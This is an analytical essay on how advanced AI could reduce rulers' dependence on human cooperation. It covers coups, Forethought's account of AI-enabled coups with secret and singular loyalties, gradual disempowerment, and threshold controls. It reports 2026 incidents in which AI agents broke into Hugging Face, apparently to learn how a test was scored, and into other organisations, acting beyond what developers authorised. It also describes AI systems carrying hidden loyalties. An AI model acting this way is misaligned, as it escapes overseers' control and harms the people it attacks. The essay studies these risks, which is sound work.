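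These are serious objections to using the theory to compare countries, and it would be a mistake to look for a real-world equivalent of the threshold of 200. But the argument about AI compares the same ruler before and after automation, and it depends only on the theory being right about the direction of the effect. A ruler who depends on fewer people can satisfy them with a smaller share of what the country produces. The criticisms don't undermine that reasoning, although they do mean that evidence from past regimes supports it less firmly than the book suggests.

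W is hard to define partly because often nobody in a dictatorship, not even the ruler, knows whose support is essential until some of it disappears.

### Why refusal matters in a coup

*Seizing Power*, Singh's study of military coups, draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. According to Lawfare's account of the book, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 50% of those in Asia had at least one attempt in that period.

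Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do, rather than as battles won by the stronger side or elections won by the more popular one. Soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the losing side is extremely dangerous, so they tend to join the side they expect others to join.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can override a soldier's own opinion. For an officer who opposes a coup, being on the winning side is worth 5 if the government wins and 3 if the plotters win, and being on the losing side is worth −10. If the coup has probability $p$ of success, joining it is worth $3p - 10(1-p)$ and resisting it is worth $5(1-p) - 10p$. Joining is better for him when $p$ is above about 54%. An army of such officers could carry out a coup that none of them wanted if each believed the others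 would join.

The number of supporters a plotter needs therefore depends on what everyone else expects to happen. A few battalions can be enough if everyone else thinks the outcome is settled. An early and visible refusal can hurt the plotters far more than the loss of one unit would, because it lowers everyone else's estimate of $p$. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of Singh's argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows.

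Expectations also protect stable democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An automated unit that simply followed orders would keep doing so even if other units refused. If a ruler had enough such units, refusal by human units would no longer spread.

Rulers who worry about their own armies currently face a trade-off between loyalty and competence. Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* formally models a dictator's choice between a personally loyal military and a professional one that is better at putting down threats from outside the regime. Either kind may defend the dictator, overthrow him or let outsiders take power. Obedient and capable machines would give him both loyalty and competence.

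### Three ways AI could replace cooperation

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove almost all of a ruler's need for human cooperation. If AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers, strikes and civil disobedience might no longer have much effect.

One of the three risk factors in the report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is singular loyalty, where an institution openly uses AI systems that obey one leader above everything else. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in armies. But the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask for obedience. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when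 laws, orders and ethics conflict, and a government in a crisis may deploy AI systems before that is settled.

Singular loyalty wouldn't remove every check at once. A president with an obedient robot army no longer needs soldiers to agree to an illegal order, but people still have to approve, buy and build the army. They can refuse, but they would have to do so before any illegal order is given, when the danger is much less obvious and they may see only a more efficient military.

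A secret loyalty also removes that opportunity. The AI system appears to serve an institution but really serves one person, who doesn't need the institution's consent. Forethought considers executives at leading AI companies the most likely source, particularly if AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed. In April 2025 it judged that hiding such a loyalty in a prominent system would be very difficult. It expects hiding one to become easier as AI takes over AI research, but it also expects detection methods to improve.

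The remaining risk factor, exclusive access, works mainly by weakening opponents. If a few people have far better AI than everyone else for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, they therefore need fewer allies. Access could narrow because fewer companies can afford to compete, or because executives and officials inside one project keep its best systems for themselves. Some restrictions have good reasons, such as keeping dangerous hacking tools from being available to everyone. Forethought proposes sharing such capabilities with several independent groups that can watch one another.

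These risks can increase one another. A company chief whose AI researchers obey only him doesn't need human engineers to help him build a secret loyalty into an AI system, and outside auditors without access to the best AI could be unable to find it. Officers who all relied on one AI adviser would also depend on whoever controlled it to tell them what the rest of the army was doing. In Singh's account, that information decides the outcome of a coup.

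Forethought points out that someone who took power in this way could then replace even loyal allies with AI. In selectorate theory's terms, those allies have almost no chance of a permanent place in the ruling coalition, whatever they have been promised. Allies who understood this would have good reason to refuse to help while the plotter still needed them. But they might not understand it in time, because automation can proceed for ordinary reasons, such as cost and military competition, before anyone has decided to seize power.

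Forethought calls this risk significant if nobody acts, but thinks countermeasures could reduce it to very low levels. It says all three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. AI has advanced since then, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can already carry out serious attacks on computer systems, though hacking a company is still far easier than replacing an army or a civil service.

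### What happens to democracy when rulers need fewer people

Power could also become concentrated more slowly than in a coup, and the argument for this starts with why elites gave most people the vote. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that they did so largely because they needed those people. Governments needed soldiers, and many European countries widened the vote around major wars. They also needed taxes to pay for those wars, and taxpayers demanded a say in return. Industrial employers came to need educated workers, which made mass schooling attractive to people who might otherwise have opposed paying for it.

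Von Knebel gives less weight to fear of an armed population. Across countries, there is little correlation between how heavily armed citizens are and how democratic the country is. This suggests that ordinary people's power has come mainly from their usefulness, which AI could reduce through automation.

Von Knebel describes two routes by which democracy could decline. In the economic route, automation increases inequality and makes elites less dependent on workers. Redistribution would then cost the rich more, so they would resist it harder and inequality would rise further. Elites might still provide basic services to keep people content, as the Gulf states do with oil money. In the military route, governments no longer need many recruits and find it cheaper to put down revolts. He admits that it is hard to generalise, because democracy is too recent to offer much data and there are confounding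 factors.

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more optimistic about rich countries. He assumes that people accept democracy if they expect to gain more from it than from an authoritarian regime, taking into account how hard it would be to impose one. Election losers have less to fear from the winners when incomes are high and fairly equal, or when they can move their wealth abroad. Excluding opponents is harder when the government has no great advantage in weapons or information.

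Boix considers two degrees of automation. Under quasi-automation, which he thinks more likely, firms still need highly skilled workers but not most others. Under full automation, they need no workers, and all income from production goes to the owners of capital. The economy would require the cooperation of only an educated minority in the first case and only the owners in the second.

He judges a full democratic crisis unlikely in advanced countries because democracies have rarely broken down in rich ones. Of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half took place in countries with incomes below $2,500 per head and none in countries above $10,000. Elections also give politicians a reason to respond when technology harms voters, for example by paying for retraining. He expects worse results in poorer countries, which have less money for such policies, and in dictatorships, where AI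 may strengthen whoever is in charge. A government could one day have a "robotized" police force, though he expects AI to matter most for gathering and using information.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates democracies, classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy in 2020, although its income was well above Boix's threshold. More importantly, every rich democracy in his data needed its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the armed forces. If that need helped keep those democracies stable, their record can't show whether they would remain stable without it. Boix notes that AI firms that need few employees might resist paying for public education.

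AI could also weaken the public's influence without reducing the number of supporters a government needs. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who must still win majority approval, so W stays at half the voters, but who need fewer resources to persuade people because of AI. A single elite in the model benefits when public opinion is almost evenly split, because it can then win a majority for a new policy with little persuasion.

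### Who would still be needed

No state has yet replaced its soldiers and police with autonomous machines on a large scale. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace the whole human defence workforce in the near term, but a ruler may not need to replace all of it. If a few battalions can sometimes carry out a coup, a few automated ones might too, provided the rest of the army did not intervene.

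Surveillance is much further along, and experience with it so far suggests that rulers still need people. The main example in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) is Iran, where AI-driven cameras installed to enforce the dress code did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The regime survived because armed men, including members of foreign militias, were willing to fire on the crowds. The death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues more generally that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because a camera can identify a protester but the person sent to make the arrest can still shirk, defect or disobey.

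Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that prediction has limits that better AI can't remove. Suppose one person in ten thousand is a real threat to the regime and a system for identifying threats is 99% accurate. In a population of a million, it catches 99 of the 100 real threats but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. Officials then have to check everyone flagged, ignore the warnings, or create new opponents by punishing thousands of innocent people.

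The arithmetic is right for a single test, but the conclusion drawn from it is too strong. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms to about 100 and still catch 98 of the real threats. Real tests share some errors, so the improvement would be smaller, and people change their behaviour to avoid detection. Still, AI could do much of the checking that now requires officials. Lian's point about enforcement would also be much weaker if robots made the arrests.

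*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Soldiers and officials may believe in a regime or fear its punishments, but AI agents do neither and could act against it. Automation would also leave many citizens redundant and angry. The argument about AI agents depends on the systems being hard to control. A ruler with AI that reliably obeyed wouldn't need it to believe in the regime or fear punishment. Citizens who lost their jobs to automation would still be angry, but they could no longer strike.

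Capable rivals are a more robust obstacle. Forethought accepts that if everyone had access to similar AI, groups could keep each other in check, and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. It sees a serious risk even when several companies have comparable AI, because an executive or head of state could exploit their existing position. It thinks the risk is much greater if a single project is far ahead. Foreign governments with strong AI would limit what a ruler could do abroad, though they might not help the people inside the country.

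Machines need power, spare parts and repairs, and for now people provide them. Suppose a regime replaces 10,000 guards with 10,000 robots and needs one technician for every 20. The number of people it depends on falls from 10,000 to 500. If 500 guards had refused to work, the regime would have lost only 5% of its guards, but if all 500 technicians refuse, the robots gradually stop working. Each technician therefore has more leverage than a guard had, unless the ruler can easily find replacements. However, 500 people are much easier to watch and to pay well than 10,000, and they lose their leverage once robots can do the repairs.

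AI's dependence on hardware protects some people more than others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between humans and AI systems, not a ruler's use of force, but one of its results applies here. A small elite that controls computing and its supply chain can stay better off than it was before AI, even with badly aligned systems, until the AI is nearly independent of human help. The rest of the population needs well-aligned AI much earlier to stay better off, if it also has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. The people who own the chips and data centres could therefore keep their leverage long after soldiers, officials and most workers had lost theirs.

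## Would the number settle at a few people or fall to zero?

The owners of chips and data centres may keep their leverage longer than anyone else, but some researchers think even they could eventually lose it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without a coup or an AI takeover. Companies, governments and individuals would hand work and decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better, until nobody could change society's overall direction.

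*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) reviews what "loss of control" means, using a distinction drawn by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Loss of control is active when an AI system undermines the people in charge, and passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Gradual disempowerment is mostly passive.

Kulveit and colleagues think two things have kept societies roughly in line with what people want. One is explicit control, which includes voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit control, which comes from the need of economies, cultures and states for human work and thought. They could not survive if they neglected people too badly. Implicit control is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

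### How the economy, culture and the state depend on people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. People therefore provide most of the demand and much of the supply. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and because the buyer earns wages too. If AI did all this work, most people would lose their income and therefore their influence over what the economy produces.

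Earlier machines took over particular tasks and workers moved to others, but AI could compete with people at almost all mental work. The change might be hard to see coming. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the first stage of automation and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not mean that workers were safe.

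A firm that required human approval for every investment would be slower than a rival that let AI decide. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. People who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, which makes them even easier to replace.

The result could be mild or severe. People might stay rich, through shares or government payments, while directing a shrinking part of the economy. Or AI businesses might bid up the prices of land, energy and raw materials until many people could no longer afford necessities.

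Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another would weaken that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users and journalists published the conversations, which became training data for later models. Unrelated models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

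Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, as the research on coups and democracy also suggests. Kulveit and colleagues add the legal system. Judges and officials apply laws with some discretion, and citizens can argue with them. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become too complicated for anyone to use without more AI.

### How losses in one area spread to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and public opinion can harm people as easily as it can protect them. The state might protect people from economic harm, and public opinion might restrain the state, but companies can also influence both. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway governments and public attitudes. A company that grew rich by replacing workers could likewise lobby against limits on automation, then use the extra profits to lobby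 harder.

Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, the payments replace lost wages. But they also make citizens depend on the government for money, reversing the dependence on citizens' taxes that has helped to keep governments accountable. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help, but it would also leave policy more exposed to whatever voters had come to want under the influence of an AI-driven culture.

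A country could refuse to automate, but it would risk falling behind countries that automated. The most powerful economies might then be in the countries whose people had the least influence.

### Keeping the vote while losing control

All of this could happen without anyone abolishing elections. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which politicians still officially make the decisions, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Oversight boards still meet, but they also rely on AI to understand what they are reviewing.

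The effective number measures how people divide influence among themselves, so it can't fall below 1, however little influence they have left. Banzhaf's idea of a decisive vote is a better way to measure that loss of influence.

Suppose three legislators with equal votes settle 100 questions a year by majority. Each is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways those two can vote. If all four are equally likely, each legislator is decisive on about 50 questions. Now suppose AI systems draft the options and carry out the decisions in a way that makes the outcome the same on 90 of the questions, however the legislators vote.

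| Questions the vote can change | Effective number by votes | Questions on which each legislator is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | about 50 |
| 10 | 3 | about 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, three people still vote, but the number with meaningful control is zero. It would also be zero if a hundred million people voted. To detect such a loss of control, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest tracking the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

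Formal approval can already mean very little. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea that launched in May 2026, on the anniversary of the Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the pro-democracy movement. The company's investigation reportedly traced the slogan to an AI tool. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and staff reportedly added the slogan later without seeking approval again. The managers could have prevented this carelessness. Gradual disempowerment would be more serious because reading the attachments would no longer help.

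### Why the process might stop at a small elite

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that most people could lose their influence in this way, but doubts that everyone would. He finds the argument convincing only when it assumes misaligned AI or ends with a small number of people in power.

His economic objection is that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI can invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems could earn wages, they could multiply so quickly that competition might push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax anything the AI systems did earn.

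On culture, Davidson argues that people with money would still choose what to read and watch, even if AI produced nearly all of it. Those who fell for harmful ideas would visibly do badly, and others would avoid copying them.

Davidson's argument about the state matters most for the number of powerholders. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If AI is operator-aligned, they can ask it whether they are about to lose power, get a truthful answer and act on it. Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and company chiefs would then be pushed aside. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

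Davidson also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. An aligned system might be wiser and less selfish than the officials it replaced, and people might get more of what they wanted. That is consistent with meaningful control as long as people can still overrule the system or take the decisions back. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. This point is weaker, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process would damage the institutions people would use to respond.

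The two sides agree about most of humanity. They disagree about whether the last few dozen people would keep their power.

### Do AI companies direct their own systems?

Davidson's reply assumes that leaders can get AI to do what they want. Events in 2026 showed that the companies building the most capable systems can't always do so. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until 20 July, according to its August incident report. For a week, OpenAI had the formal right to direct those agents but did not know what they had done. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

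In both cases agents acted outside what their developers had authorised, so having the right to direct a system is different from actually directing it. But the failures were limited. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from trying to take power. Both companies were able to pause some of their work afterwards.

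Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control of one part of a system without losing control of the whole. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. The incidents of 2026 resemble one or two flooded compartments. They give some reason to doubt that leaders will have reliably obedient AI, but they are not evidence for gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every system followed its instructions.

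### How leaders could lose control too

Several of the paper's authors replied to Davidson in the comments under his post. Jan Kulveit questioned whether formal power would keep giving its holders real power. His example was Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name and whose predecessors go back to about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no control over either.

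Kulveit expects something similar inside governments and large companies, because he thinks their AI systems will serve the institution rather than the person at the top. If the US government's AI obeyed the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects officials and citizens to fight that. If it served the government as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals.

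Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. The example is also weak because the power that kings lost went to other people, so the number of powerholders rose. The same happened when English landowners lost ground to industrialists, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence that owning capital may not protect anyone in a period of rapid growth. These cases show that an elite can be displaced, but not that humans as a whole can lose power.

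A stronger reply came from another author, who argued that leaders might knowingly give up control, even of a perfectly obedient AI. A company chief could accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which the AI would no longer be under human control. Leaders who made this deal would gain an advantage in the meantime, and rivals who cared about the longer term would have to make the same deal or drop out.

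Chin and colleagues argue that control is not always zero-sum and that several parties can lose it at once. All the leaders could therefore lose control without somebody or something else gaining it. For example, two booksellers on Amazon once used software that set prices automatically, and the two programs reacted to each other until one book was priced at over $23 million, too high for either seller to hope to sell it. Both sellers had lost control of the price without anyone gaining it. Something similar could happen on a much larger scale. Three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025, so a fault at one of them could disrupt many firms at once.

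Competition between governments or AI companies could work like the booksellers' software. Each leader would respond sensibly to the others, but together they would produce a result that none of them had chosen or could stop.

### What it costs to keep people in charge

Whether the number reaches zero depends largely on how much leaders would have to sacrifice to stay in control. In a simple example, two teams of people and AI systems compete. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same, but requires that its people stay in charge. If this requirement slows Team B down, Team A wins, and its people have already given up control.

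Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that, with obedient AI, the requirement would barely disadvantage B. B's AI could compete just as hard as A's and still leave the final say over the winnings to B's people. Shareholders and directors would insist on this out of self-interest, so rivals wouldn't need to agree on anything.

The reply works if staying in charge sets a team back slightly once, but not if it keeps slowing the team's growth. Suppose the teams start out equal and A doubles in size every year. If B loses 10% of its size once and then keeps pace, it will always have about 47% of the total. If B instead grows by 90% a year, its share falls to 37% after ten years and 7% after fifty.

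Even a one-off delay can matter in a close race where only the first team to finish survives. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and spends one month trying to make its AI obedient. Its chance of finishing first drops from a half to a third. If that month of work succeeds only half the time, B's chance of winning with its people in charge is one in six.

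When staying in control requires a large sacrifice, leaders can do it only if their rivals make the same sacrifice. Davidson thinks they could probably agree to this because there are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. A simple game shows when repeated dealings help. Its numbers are invented and represent one leader's yearly gain in wealth and security.

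| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps people in charge | 3 | 0 |
| Leader hands over to AI | 5 | 1 |

In a single year, handing over is better whatever the rival does. But suppose the game continues indefinitely, each leader discounts the future by 10% a year, and any betrayal leads both to hand over from then on. Keeping the agreement is then worth 30 in total, while breaking it is worth 5 now plus 9 later, or 14, so both leaders keep it. If one year's advantage is enough to eliminate the rival, however, the leader who breaks the agreement gets 5 every year, worth 50 in total, and the agreement fails. Repetition protects an agreement only if the victim notices the betrayal and can still retaliate.

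Davidson also sets out the best opposing case he can. In it, about 20 companies lead in AI, countries form several competing blocs, and hundreds of senior people would have to agree. No country can verify another's AI without inspecting its code and training data, and none will allow inspection because they fear leaks. People adopt ideologies that justify handing over control, and they prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. One of the paper's authors added that even leaders who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

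If coordination is the main obstacle to keeping humans in control, a world with ten powerholders may be less likely to end up with none than a world with thousands, because ten people can reach an agreement more easily. Spreading power widely could then make human control harder to preserve, unless the powerholders act through institutions that can make binding agreements for them.

Several AI company leaders publicly supported slowing down in September 2026, but neither Anthropic's conditional promise nor the voluntary White House accord requires rival companies to slow down together.

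## How many decision-makers do checks and balances need?

If a few people end up controlling advanced AI, they may still be able to restrain one another. The simplest arrangement is threshold control, under which at least k of n keyholders must agree to an action. The United States Air Force has long used it for nuclear missiles, so that no officer can launch one alone. In an AI project, the rule might cover copying the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), retraining the model to obey different people, or connecting it to weapons.

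### Three keys out of five

Suppose a project has five keyholders who decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of going along with a particular abuse. If any one of them could act alone, the chance of the abuse going ahead would be 41%. If at least three must agree, it is only 0.86%. The probability that a given trio agrees while the other two refuse is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%, and there are ten possible trios, which gives 0.81%. The cases where four or five agree add another 0.05%.

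If there is also a 5% chance that all five belong to one faction that wants the abuse, the total chance of abuse rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. The rule makes no difference when all five belong to that faction, because everyone turns their key.

Stricter rules also block legitimate actions, because keyholders may misjudge a proposal, be away or hold out for something in return. The last column assumes that each keyholder has a 90% chance of approving a legitimate action.

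| Keys needed | Abuse passes, all independent | Abuse passes, 5% chance of one faction | Legitimate action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 44% | over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 59% |

Requiring all five keys stops nearly all independent abuse, but it barely reduces the danger from a faction and blocks 40% of legitimate actions.

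Adding keyholders has the same limit. With nine keyholders and a threshold of five, independent abuse passes only 0.09% of the time, a tenth of the figure for three of five. But with the 5% chance of a faction included, abuse still passes 5.1% of the time. Picking the original five from bodies that don't answer to one another would help more. If that cut the chance of a faction from 5% to 1%, abuse would pass 1.8% of the time.

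Adding keyholders can even make abuse more likely. Suppose that in a frightening crisis each keyholder independently has a 60% chance of going along with an abuse. The abuse then passes 68% of the time if three of five keyholders must agree, and 73% of the time if five of nine must. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785, showing that when each voter is more likely than not to favour an option, a larger group is more likely to choose it by majority vote.

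The best threshold also depends on the action. Suppose the five keyholders judge independently, and each has a 50% chance of noticing that a training run is dangerous. If any one of them can halt it, a dangerous run gets stopped 97% of the time, compared with 50% if three must agree. But if each keyholder wrongly objects to 5% of safe runs, letting any one of them halt a run would interrupt 23% of safe runs. A project might reasonably accept that and let one person stop a run while requiring three to start it.

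Cryptography can help restrain whoever runs the servers, which a written rule won't do. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number into shares. If two people are needed to recover the secret, each keyholder gets one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point doesn't, because lines in every direction pass through it. If three people are needed, a parabola replaces the line.

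If the secret number unlocks encrypted weights, two of the five keyholders together can't read them. But once three have rebuilt the number, any of them can keep a copy. Newer methods avoid this by having each keyholder sign an order separately, without assembling the key. Neither approach protects a model that is already running, unlocked, on machines one person controls.

### Groups that expel their own members

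Threshold control also assumes that the keyholders stay the same. Three of the five might agree to take away the other two's keys, and then two of those three might take away the third's. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; final version published in 2008) shows when such purges stop.

In the model, each person has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can expel the rest, who lose their power for good. Members can't make binding promises, so those who carry out one purge can't guarantee that they won't carry out another. Everyone thinks ahead and cares most about belonging to the final group, then about their share of the spoils, which is larger when the other members have less combined power.

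Take a group whose members have nearly equal power, with no exact ties:

| Members | What happens | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is nobody to expel | 1 |
| 2 | The stronger has just over half the power and expels the weaker | 1 |
| 3 | Two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be next and refuses | 3 |
| 4 | Three expel the fourth and are then safe from each other | 3 |
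| 5 | Three have about 60% of the power and expel two | 3 |
| 6 | Three with just over half the power expel the other three | 3 |
| 7 | Three don't have enough power, and anyone who helped them would be next | 7 |

The group of seven is safe for the same reason as the group of three. Four members could expel the other three, but the four would then shrink to three. The three who expect to survive need a fourth member's help, and that member can foresee being expelled next. Members protect one another, even if they all dislike each other, because a smaller group would be unsafe for some of them.

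Each stable size is one more than double the last, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. In a group twice a stable size, a subgroup of the stable size can still have just over half the power, but adding one more member to the group prevents this.

If a fourth person joins a stable group of three, only one person has to leave, and the remaining three are as safe as before. In the model, the strongest of the four leaves, because the others get larger shares without them. A newcomer who is slightly stronger than the original three would therefore be the one to leave. Losing a member can do more damage. If one member of a group of seven dies, three of the remaining six also lose their places.

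Being powerful can be a disadvantage in larger groups too. If four people have 3, 4, 5 and 10 units of power, the first three together have 12 of the 22 units. None of them has more than half of the 12, so they can expel the fourth and then stop. The person with 10 can't find allies to prevent this, because in any smaller group they would have more than half of the power and could expel whoever had joined them. With 13 units instead of 10, that person would have a majority alone and could expel everybody else.

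If the threshold for expulsion is raised to more than two thirds of the power, the same reasoning gives stable sizes of 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on. Two people can now coexist because neither can expel the other.

Acemoglu and colleagues infer that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. Argentina's junta of 1976 had three members, but a simpler explanation is that the army, navy and air force each supplied one. Ancient Rome gives mixed support. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus shared power until Crassus died in 53 BC, and within four years the other two were at war. In the next triumvirate, however, Octavian pushed out Lepidus while all three members were alive, which the model doesn't predict. He later defeated Antony.

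Real groups often behave differently because the model's assumptions don't hold for them. Winners of a purge may take over the losers' soldiers or computers, which changes everyone's power for the next round. People may misjudge one another's strength or fail to think several purges ahead. Most importantly, many groups can make binding promises. Anthropic has seven founders, which is a stable number in the model, but they need that stability less because a court can enforce their voting agreement. The model fits best when a group controls something so powerful that no court could enforce anything against the group, as might be true of a committee in charge of a superintelligence.

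### Why a leader might want a council that can remove him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that an ambitious leader may need to accept a council with the power to depose him in order to gain power at all. A leader recruits supporters, whom Myerson calls captains, by promising to reward them after victory. Once he has won, he doesn't need them again until a challenger appears, so he is tempted to keep the rewards for himself, and captains who foresee this won't fight for him.

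In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler collects 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and fighting costs each captain 5. If each side has 30 captains, the ruler must promise each of his 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. These payments total 75 a year, leaving him 15. Allowing for the risk of defeat and a discount rate of about 5% a year, keeping the promise is worth 100 to him, while keeping all 90 a year until a challenger defeats him is worth 360.

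Whether the promise is credible depends on what the captains can do about a betrayal:

- Under an absolute leader, each captain deals with him separately and doesn't learn how he treats the others. He can cheat some of them and keep the rest.
- In a weak court, the captains talk to one another, and if he cheats one, none of them will fight for him next time. Cheating is still worth 360, so they don't believe him.
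- In a strong court, they can depose him immediately. Cheating is then worth nothing, and paying them is worth 100, so they believe him.

An absolute leader can't credibly recruit anyone if rivals bring more than about 12 captains each. That limit rises to about 16 for a leader with a weak court and 38 for one with a strong court. A leader who accepts a real check can therefore defeat one who doesn't.

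Myerson also considers groups of equals who share the revenue. In the same example, competing groups of this kind settle at 18 members, compared with 30 supporters under a single leader with a strong court. The groups of equals are smaller because they must give every new member a full share, while a single leader can pay a newcomer just enough to join. Members of a ruling committee therefore have a selfish reason to keep it small, even if more members would make it stronger.

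Tyrants such as Stalin, who terrorised his own court, are an obvious difficulty for Myerson's argument. Myerson answers that Stalin kept his courtiers too suspicious of one another to act together, and that his early supporters had misjudged him. Rulers can also weaken a court by choosing who sits in it. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reviews research on why dictators appoint loyalists to posts that require competence, and explains these appointments as a way of surviving threats such as palace coups.

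The argument assumes that the leader needs people who could refuse to help, so a leader with obedient AI could do without a court. But he would probably need human help to build the AI. While he still depends on them, the engineers and officials who help should, on Myerson's reasoning, insist on a council that can remove him.

They should also insist on a strong court. A weak court can only withhold help when the next challenger comes, so its threat shrinks as challengers become rarer. If one AI project is far ahead of every rival, there may never be another serious challenger, and a council that can refuse to help the leader but can't remove him or her would be almost useless.

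### Which people add a check

Adding a person to a decision doesn't always add a restraint. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) calls a person or body a veto player if their agreement is needed to change the status quo. The American president and the two chambers of Congress are veto players, whereas a British government with a solid majority is usually the only one in its system. Change is harder when there are more veto players and when they want different things. It is also harder when each body is united, because a proposer can't win over part of it.

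For example, a project might spend 60% of its computing power on safety research and give every director a veto over changes to that figure. Each director accepts any change that brings the figure closer to the one they want. If one wants 20% and another wants 40%, both will accept any new figure between 20% and 60%.

| Third director wants | Changes the third accepts | Changes all three accept |
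|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% to 60% | 20% to 60% |
| 80% | 60% to 100% | none |

The director who wants 30% adds no check, because they accept everything the other two accept. Political scientists call such a veto player "absorbed". The director who wants 80% prevents any change. A board of 20 directors who all want between 20% and 40% would restrain a cut in safety research no more than the original two did.

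When there are several issues, a director who is between two others on each one can still add a check. For example, two directors might disagree about both the speed of development and how much to publish, while a third is between them on both issues but wants a different mixture of speed and openness. The third director adds no check only if their preferred combination lies on the straight line between the combinations the other two prefer.

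Ten officials from one administration may restrain a leader less than three people from rival institutions. But more disagreement isn't always better, because vetoes preserve whatever happens by default. Each new veto player makes training harder to stop if it continues until a council votes to end it, but harder to continue if the council has to renew it every month.

### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

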